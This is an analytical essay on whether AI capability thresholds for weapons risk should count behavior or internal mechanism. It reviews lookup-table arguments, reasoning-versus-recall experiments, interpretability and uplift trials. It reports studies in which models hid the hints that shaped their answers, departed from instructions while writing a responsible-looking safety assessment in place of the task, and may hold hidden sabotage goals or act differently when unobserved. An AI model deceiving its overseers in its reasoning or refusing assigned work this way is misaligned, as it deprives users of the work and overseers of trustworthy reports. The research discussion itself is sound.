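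Good scores can mislead. A student who cheats, for example, performs well without being competent. Professional exams are a particular problem because a person who passes one has usually learned much that the exam doesn't cover, and Chen and colleagues point out that the same may not be true of a model. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question testing models on benchmarks meant for humans.

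A model can also contain a competence that does not show in its performance. Millière and Rathkopf cite research on a small network that had already formed a general method for a type of arithmetic, but leftover memorized answers still interfered with its results on new problems. A threshold defined by mechanism might count that network as capable before it could do the task well.

### Block's lookup table

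Some people will still feel that reciting stored answers is never a real ability, however well it works. The best-known argument in this area is Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which attacks the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list would be extremely long but finite, because there are a limited number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, a simple machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those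 three lines, and so on.

This machine could carry on any one-hour conversation, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

Block says outright that the machine has the capacity for sensible conversation, and he needs it to, since otherwise it would not be a counterexample. He denies that this capacity, which is what capability thresholds are about, amounts to intelligence.

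Suppose a government's weapons scientists spent decades building a table of this kind, with an expert answer to every question a novice could type about making a biological weapon, and to every follow-up. The table could cross OpenAI's or Anthropic's capability threshold, since both depend on the help a model gives, however the model produces it. It would also pass Harding and Sharadin's behavioral test, because a relevant change to the question would lead to a different entry and a mere rewording would not. They accept that if Kevin had memorized every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Only a threshold with mechanism in its definition would exclude the table, even though a novice could use it as a complete weapons manual.

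Block compared his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end. But that person has to hear each question, which matters for security because the radio becomes harmless if the expert at the other end walks away. The scientists who built the machine's table have already done their work, and anyone who copies the table gets all of it.

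Chen and colleagues give a much smaller example, comparing two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the distance in a table of measurements. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test the table gets 83 percent right and the formula only 76 percent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Chen and colleagues say that which system understands falling objects better depends on whether understanding consists of good performance or good performance is only evidence of it. It is easier to say which system is more useful. If users only ask about times in the table, the table is more useful. But if someone asks about 2.5 seconds and the table only has entries for whole seconds, the table has no answer, while the formula gives about 31 meters.

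### Why no real model is Block's machine

Block's table is far too big to build. Even if prompts were all exactly 100 tokens long, about a short paragraph, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 50,000^100 possible prompts. That is about 10^470, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 makes sense, that leaves 10^70 sensible prompts. If a model had a trillion parameters, and each one could somehow store a complete answer, there would still be 10^58 sensible prompts for every stored answer.

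Block anticipated this objection, and estimated that his machine would need about 10^1500 conversations. He replied that he was arguing about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. That is a fair reply when the goal is to define intelligence, but a developer has to classify models that exist. Shieber (2006) argued that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, can provide statistical rather than logical proof if we consider only machines that someone could physically build. For example, a table that covered half of all possible questions would have less than a one in a million chance of covering all 20 that a tester picked at random.

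The size argument depends on the words "at random". The recall model only had to store near-copies of 100 questions, not 10^70 answers. The argument shows that no model has memorized everything, but a model could still have memorized a particular test, or even most of what one attacker would ask about one weapon.

Many systems are also possible between a pure table and a fully general method. Block himself suggested a hybrid of a modest number of stored conversations and some of the tricks used in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. Even the recall model must do some processing to match a reworded question with the right memory. Experiments on how models reason can help show where real systems fall in this range.

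### Does the method have to be human?

Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that if a model matches human performance by a different method, its method can't be general. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if its procedure differs from the one people use, and that it might well add better than people do.

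A threshold that required "genuine reasoning" could easily lead evaluators into this error. If they pictured an expert working from first principles, they might dismiss a model that diagnosed failed experiments in an unfamiliar way, and release it without safeguards. Even experts may not work from first principles, since they presumably recognize many faults because they have seen them before. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

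Someone who thinks that process is part of ability can rightly reply that ruling out some processes doesn't mean insisting on the human one. Block imagined Martians who behaved like us but had very different psychologies, and said that denying their intelligence would be crude chauvinism. His view excludes only certain ways of producing behavior, such as searching a list of other people's replies. He also described a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but it would be strange to say that he can play brilliant chess. Millière and Rathkopf themselves accept something close to this. They say that a model with a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle sums outside the table.

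But that reason is about what the model would do with a new sum. Jones's trick has the same weakness, since it fails when he faces one grandmaster alone. In both examples, the bad process leads to bad behavior that the right test would reveal. The two views differ only when the stored answers cover every case that could come up. The size argument rules this out for open-ended conversation, but it can happen in a small domain. For example, a phone could store the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Someone who cares about process will say that the phone is not adding, even though it would meet the needs of a shopkeeper who only adds pairs of two-digit numbers.

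## Can reasoning be told apart from pattern-matching?

A phone that adds by looking up stored sums of two-digit numbers fails on three-digit numbers. Researchers often test whether language models reason by looking for this kind of failure. They change a problem's surface details, such as its names, numbers or setting, while keeping the underlying method the same, and measure how much of the model's success carries over.

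"Pattern-matching" covers more than memorization. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorization as reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly, which usually works only if the wording barely changes. A pattern-matching model might instead recognize a type of problem and reuse the usual steps. A model that reasons, in the sense these experiments can test, uses a method that fits the problem's structure, so it can cope when the problem changes. Chen and colleagues trace a similar idea to the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

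This makes the contrast a matter of degree. One simple measure is the score on the altered problems divided by the score on the originals. If the recall model falls from 90 to 40 on new laboratory questions and the general model falls from 90 to 88, the first keeps 44 percent of its score and the second keeps 98 percent. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, which is often difficult to arrange.

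### Altered problems

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks and on versions with changed rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary base 10. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, the answer is 100, because each column adds up to nine (7 + 2, then 2 + 6 plus the carried 1), which is written as 0 with 1 carried. A model with a general method for addition should get both right.

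The models did much worse under the changed rules, and in some arithmetic tests their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood each new rule by asking an easier question about it, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually got these right, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its decline.

All four models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarer but closer to base 10. This suggests they relied partly on memory. But they beat random guessing on most of the altered tasks, and models that did well on the ordinary versions usually did well on the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

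In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates, filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Many small models lost several points, but GPT-4o scored 95 percent on the originals and 94.9 percent on the new versions. Critics proposed a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under its assumptions.

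Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell to 63 percent on problems like this.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these failures as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. This is plausible, since almost every number in a school math problem matters and a model could easily learn to use them all. But o1-mini did the rest of the calculation correctly, so the mistake shows a bad habit in reading the question and is weaker evidence about whether the model can add and multiply.

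Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on newer models in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictional versions of each passage, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Totals still added up and events stayed in order, so the same steps led to the answer.

All nine models did worse on the fictional passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, fell from 95.67 to 92.30 percent, so its error rate rose from about 4.3 to 7.7 percent. If the models had been reciting facts about the real world, many of their wrong answers should have matched those facts. On reasoning questions, only 1.0 to 3.2 percent did. Familiar material seems to help models work through a passage even when they aren't copying a stored answer, though Tighidet and colleagues could not explain how.

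| Model | Change to the problems | Original score (%) | Altered score (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New names and numbers | 95.0 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | New names and numbers | 87.0 | 79.1 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | Irrelevant detail added | 95.0 | 63.1 | 66 |
| o1-preview | Irrelevant detail added | 96.0 | 77.4 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fictional passages | 95.7 | 92.3 | 96 |
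| OLMo 3 7B Think | Fictional passages | 80.9 | 75.6 | 93 |

By this measure, five of the six results are closer to the general model's 98 percent than to the recall model's 44 percent. But the result depends heavily on what researchers change. GPT-4o's score did not fall when they changed the names and numbers, but it fell by a third when they added one irrelevant detail.

A low score on unusual problems is harder to interpret when there is no familiar version for comparison. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports six recent models' scores on open-ended questions about how events would unfold if the world were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but the questions could be hard for any method.

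A model can also have a suitable method and not use it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models trained on other models' written reasoning chose strategies based more on irrelevant words in the question than on its structure. On arithmetic with altered rules, making such a model backtrack and check its work, for instance by starting its answer with "Okay", improved performance by up to 60 percent. An evaluator who hadn't tried this might have concluded that the model had no general method.

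### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried another approach. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they used puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

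"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles of increasing size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. They did no better when the prompt contained the exact procedure for solving the puzzle.

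Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few river-crossing examples of that size in training. They concluded that reasoning models don't develop a general ability to solve problems beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out a serious mistake in Apple's river-crossing test. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple still marked models as failing.

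Lawsen also asked several models for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and their programs were mostly correct. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise and the recall model could have memorized it. According to The Decoder's *AI response paper was just a joke*, Lawsen wrote the paper largely with Claude and later said it was a joke full of errors.

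The point about impossible puzzles was correct, though. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, and it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes even 100 pairs easy, because one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn, repeating the same routine for a total of 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

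Apple's Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so the model never had to write out a long solution. It still began to fail at around 8 disks.

Even this doesn't show that the model lacked a general method, because a model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks, yet it got through more than 100 moves with 10.

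The experiment in *LEAD* (2026) can help separate these explanations. It gives the model the best strategy and has it write down the position of the disks after every move. Researchers can then see whether the model chose a wrong move or chose correctly but lost track of the disks. Only a wrong choice suggests that it wasn't following the method.

### Looking inside the model

Two methods can give the same answers to every question in a test. To distinguish them, researchers can try to trace the computation that produced an answer.

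In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They then traced which features influenced others on the way to an answer.

In one example, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the middle step did affect the answer. They also found a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin,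 which suggests the model was using both reasoning and a memorized shortcut.

The model also combined memory with method when it did addition. To add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer, while another used the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same circuitry in quite different settings, where the model had to add without being asked. The stored facts were therefore part of a procedure that carried over to new cases.

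*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reached a similar conclusion about other models. It found that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. For instance, one neuron responds when the result is between 4 and 6 and makes the answer "5" more likely. None of these rules can add, but many of them together can single out the right answer. The models neither looked up whole sums nor followed the procedure that children learn at school.

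These explanations cover only a little of what the models do. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only part of the computation. Anthropic acknowledges in its post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Nikankin and colleagues could account for most of their models' accuracy, but only on short arithmetic problems. A useful answer about a failed experiment may be hundreds of words long and draw on dozens of facts, which makes it much harder to trace.

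A single internal signal that distinguished reasoning from recall would be more practical. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses a claim by Hong and colleagues that one "direction", a particular weighted combination of internal activity, governs the balance between the two. Such a direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for facts. But a developer assessing the recall model needs to know how the model reached its answer, which is harder to determine because a model could answer the same laboratory question by reasoning or by recall.

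### What a model writes about its reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than tracing its internal computations. But the chain of thought is useful evidence of mechanism only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a note that an expert favors answer C. If the model switches to C when the hint is there, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used this method and found that the rate at which models revealed hints they had used was often below 20 percent.

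*Lie to Me* (2026), by Young, later reported faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 open-weight models. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a possible reason. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same.

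Researchers can also corrupt a step in the chain of thought and see whether the answer becomes less likely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* summarizes one experiment in which steps stopped affecting the answer about 70 to 85 percent of the way through. By then the model had apparently settled on its answer.

Models that make the same mistake can give very different accounts of it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where models departed from their instructions while working with conflicting sources. GPT-4o typically wrote about the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet more often wrote a responsible-looking safety assessment instead of doing the task. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without the original instructions would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

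Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a false account of its arithmetic. When the Anthropic researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the textbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned separately how to add.

Chains of thought can still be informative despite these results. METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning has to contain much of the computation. This makes a chain of thought more informative for a long cyberattack than for a multiple-choice question. The recall model could write several paragraphs of sensible diagnosis for a laboratory question it has memorized without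 using any of them to reach its answer.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Researchers can rarely be sure that a test answer is missing from a model's training data. An open problem in mathematics is an exception, because nobody has the answer yet.

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model can't have retrieved the proof, because no one had disproved the conjecture before.

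The models also did not simply try every possibility. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

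The models combined techniques from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do, and someone could still call this pattern-matching. But if the term covers new proofs of famous problems, calling a model a pattern-matcher gives a developer little reason to expect it to fail on unfamiliar problems.

But the proofs don't show how a model would work in biology. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof line by line, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of problems that are marked automatically. A model can also make many attempts and discard the failures. Checking one suggestion in a laboratory may take days or weeks, so the model has much less feedback to learn from.

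A mathematical problem also usually comes with everything needed to state it precisely, whereas the description of a failed experiment may omit the cause, such as a contaminated bottle that nobody thought to mention. A model can't deduce that from what it's told, so it would have to suggest useful checks. Practical experience may matter more for this than skill at long deductions.

Published proofs are also selected successes, so they don't show how often the models failed. A novice in a laboratory, who can't check answers quickly, would need a much more reliable model. The proofs are themselves behavioral evidence. They rule out retrieval of a stored proof as the mechanism, but they don't show how the model found the new one.

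### What can a developer establish about a model today?

A developer can quite easily detect a model like the recall model by using a fresh set of questions, such as the one OpenAI built for Astra, because a drop from 90 to 40 correct answers out of 100 is far too large to be chance.

Smaller differences are harder to detect. If a model scores about 90 percent on one set of 100 questions and somewhat less on another, a gap of up to about 9 points could easily be due to chance. Tighidet and colleagues found an overall drop of 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which a test of that size could not reliably detect. They detected it because they had 1,200 original questions, each with ten fictional versions.

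The developer can also examine the model's internals on a few important questions. If changing an intermediate step changes the answer in the expected way, as it did with Texas and California, that is good evidence that the model used the step. The evidence covers only the questions examined, and outsiders usually can't run the test because they don't have the weights. A chain of thought is available for every answer, and one that mentions a remembered protocol is a useful lead. But the hint experiments show that a model may leave out what influenced it, so one that mentions no protocol doesn't rule out recall.

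These methods can show how far a frontier model's success carries over within a particular kind of task, but not whether the model reasons in general or only matches patterns. Even if a model has proved many theorems, a developer has to test it on problems with improvised laboratory equipment to learn whether it can help a novice with such equipment.

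## Why might behavior be all that matters?

If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims are no better off because the model was only reciting. This intuition lies behind the case for leaving mechanism out of capability thresholds. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capability thresholds exist so that developers apply safeguards before a model contributes to severe harm.
2. A model's contribution to harm depends on what it does and what it enables people to do.
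3. Two models that do and enable the same things in every relevant situation are therefore equally dangerous.
4. A threshold should treat equally dangerous models alike, so its definition shouldn't mention mechanism.

If this is right, a developer can apply a threshold without settling whether a model reasons, which current methods can't do anyway.

### Testing the argument

The Frontier Model Forum describes the capabilities listed in developers' policies as ones that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Mechanism could affect which safeguards work. If the recall model's dangerous answers all came from a few hundred documents, its developer might remove those documents and retrain it. This would probably achieve less with the general model, which could work out some of the missing material itself. But a developer chooses between safeguards only after deciding that a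 model needs them, and either model could need them.

Hidden goals raise a harder objection to the claim that harm depends on what a model does or enables. A model that has the goal of sabotaging its developer seems more dangerous than one that doesn't, even if the two have behaved identically so far. A defender of the argument can reply that the first model is more dangerous because it would act differently in some situation, perhaps when nobody was watching. A goal that wouldn't change the model's behavior in any situation would never hurt anyone.

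It is hard to deny that two models are equally dangerous if they behave the same in every relevant situation, but only because "every relevant situation" covers so much. It includes every question an attacker might ask, with any equipment, after any jailbreak or further training. Suppose laboratory problems vary in only ten ways, such as the temperature or the age of the materials, with five possibilities for each. That makes almost 10 million problems (5^10), and a test with 100 questions covers about one in 100,000 of them. The recall model and the general model may differ on the rest, so the argument doesn't show that they are equally dangerous.

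The last step of the argument also has a gap. Laws sometimes define an offense by something easier to check than the harm itself, such as the level of alcohol in a driver's blood. If developers could measure mechanism as reliably as the police measure blood alcohol, and if it predicted danger as well as blood alcohol does, they might reasonably include it in the definition of a threshold. They are far from being able to do this because they can trace only a small part of what a model computes.

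So the argument gives developers a good reason, for now, to define thresholds by behavior, but not to ignore mechanism as evidence. They have to apply safeguards before anyone misuses a model, so they must predict its behavior in untested situations, and facts about its training data or internals may improve the prediction. Someone who holds the full behavior-only view has to show that this evidence is not worth having. The best grounds for that concern what people can measure and check in practice.

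### Known and novel threats

Help with a known weapon, the lower tier in the companies' biological thresholds, may require only recall. Others have already solved most of the problems a novice would face in repeating known work, so a model could help by recalling the right solution and explaining it clearly.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic uses test results to judge whether the model crosses the company's threshold for known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that the model may cross the threshold. That conclusion would hold whether the model had remembered the answers or derived them, as long as it could give a real attacker equally good ones.

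Helping with a new weapon usually requires success beyond the training data, but a developer can define that by behavior too, as success on problems whose solutions nobody has published. Anthropic used such problems from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, Mythos 5.1 received a set of RNA sequences with a score for each, without being told what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score well. Because the data were unpublished, Anthropic was highly confident that contamination could not explain the results. The model's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of the 57 people who had taken the same test. Anthropic treats this as an early indicator, which is not enough by itself to show that a model can design dangerous new sequences.

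Reviewers who worked with Mythos 5.1 in longer exercises found that it rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. This pattern may well be a sign of recall, but the reviewers found it by observing the model's behavior, and it would also be evidence against novelty under a behavioral definition.

OpenAI has also described novelty in behavioral terms. Its *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 came up with new changes to a common procedure for copying DNA that made the procedure 79 times as efficient. Another laboratory could check the improvement without knowing how GPT-5 arrived at the changes.

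A threshold that required reasoning could miss a serious danger. Suppose a secret weapon design leaked onto an obscure website and from there into a model's training data. The model could recite the design without reasoning, and its users would have the design for a weapon that defenders had never seen.

Behavioral definitions do not make the threshold for new weapons easy to apply. Anthropic treated the earlier Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

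### What trials with people have found

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) set off much of the recent concern about biology. Each question lists several statements, usually between 4 and 10, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones, so a guess on a question with 4 statements has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that the leading model of the time did better than 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialties. But the test measures only knowledge, and, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A threshold for helping novices also depends on what novices do with the answers, so researchers have run trials to measure uplift directly.

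The early trials found little benefit from using a language model. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over using the internet alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable they were.

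Newer models helped much more with written work. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets to solve on paper or a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

The research group Active Site then ran a trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 novices, who were randomly divided into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that modeled the steps of producing a virus. Of the 77 people with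 models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This result is weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of people would finish without models and 40 percent with them. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through almost every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

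Amazon ran a larger trial of one of its own models before release. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had the model and others had only a search engine. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, and the experts who graded the plans didn't know which were made with the model.

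Before the trial, Gupta and colleagues defined material uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale. The improvement had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level often enough to pass the study's cut-off for all four kinds of weapon, but the plans showed material uplift only for radiological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards and retested the model, it no longer met the criteria. A developer that looked only at the quality of the model's instruction would have reached the same verdict for all four kinds of weapon.

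Anthropic has tried a harmless task that is closer to original research. It paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1, the model they used. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped.

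Even a precise measurement of uplift doesn't directly measure harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught, and better laboratory work doesn't supply all of these.

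### Why high scores and small uplift can coexist

The users are part of the explanation. Experts write the questions in tests like SecureBio's, so they already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognize a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch its mistakes, while other users carried them forward.

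A laboratory project also differs from a test question because it needs many good answers in a row. Advice with a 90 percent chance of being right at each of 20 independent steps has only about a 12 percent chance of being right at all of them. Someone with experience can recover from a mistake. Some techniques are also easier to show than to describe, which may be why both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

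The models' own mistakes mattered more than the first analysis suggested. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a team from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. One task began with planning on a computer. By the original count, 56 people with models had requested the right materials for it, but only 12 of them (21 percent) completed it. This made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

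Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. The rate for novices in general could be lower, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. The models had often given bad advice at the planning stage. The researchers report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

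Mechanism may partly explain this. The older models coped less well with poorly written questions, as a model that relied on matching memorized cases might. But mechanism can't easily explain why the same models did better alone than when a novice used them. Small uplift is therefore poor evidence that a model only matches patterns. Even the general model would be little help to someone who never described the problem properly, and the recall model could help a lot with a task it had memorized.

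When a threshold is defined by how much a model helps people, whether the model crosses it depends partly on how skilled those people are. If the public gets better at using models, a model could cross such a threshold a year after its release without changing. In a METR (2026) essay, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial writes that it measured the models' abilities together with the participants' skill at using them, so it may underestimate what a more practiced user could achieve. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

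### What outsiders can measure and check

Active Site, which doesn't build frontier models, tested the models of three companies that do, without needing the models' weights or training data. It registered its main measure of success in advance, and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design. When SecureBio and RAND later doubted one of the conclusions, they could check it against the notebooks and chat records.

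Outsiders would find it much harder to audit a claim about mechanism than one about behavior. A company might announce that its model had reached a high score through memorized cases, based on internal tracing that nobody else could repeat. If the claim lowered the company's obligations, outsiders would have good reason to distrust it. They could test it indirectly by writing new questions, but then they would be measuring behavior.

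This is the strongest practical argument for thresholds that depend only on behavior, though it applies better to some behavioral tests than others. Anthropic ran much of its weapons testing on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Outsiders can't normally repeat those tests unless the developer gives them that version.

Trials are also slow. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its cost, which METR puts at $1.9 million, was within the range of the better-known biology tests. The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to every model. It adds that this would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk are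 tolerable. A company that has published a model's weights can't reliably tighten safeguards later, because it can't take the weights back.

### "It's only pattern-matching"

If a threshold required genuine reasoning, a company that didn't want to pay for safeguards could always argue that its model wasn't really reasoning. Experiments would seldom settle the matter, so the company could keep arguing for as long as it liked.

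Someone can doubt that models reason without making this excuse. Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" draws conclusions about what models can solve, and does not argue that companies could do without safeguards. The excuse also requires inferring "the model isn't dangerous" from "the model is pattern-matching", and that inference fails whenever the patterns cover what an attacker needs.

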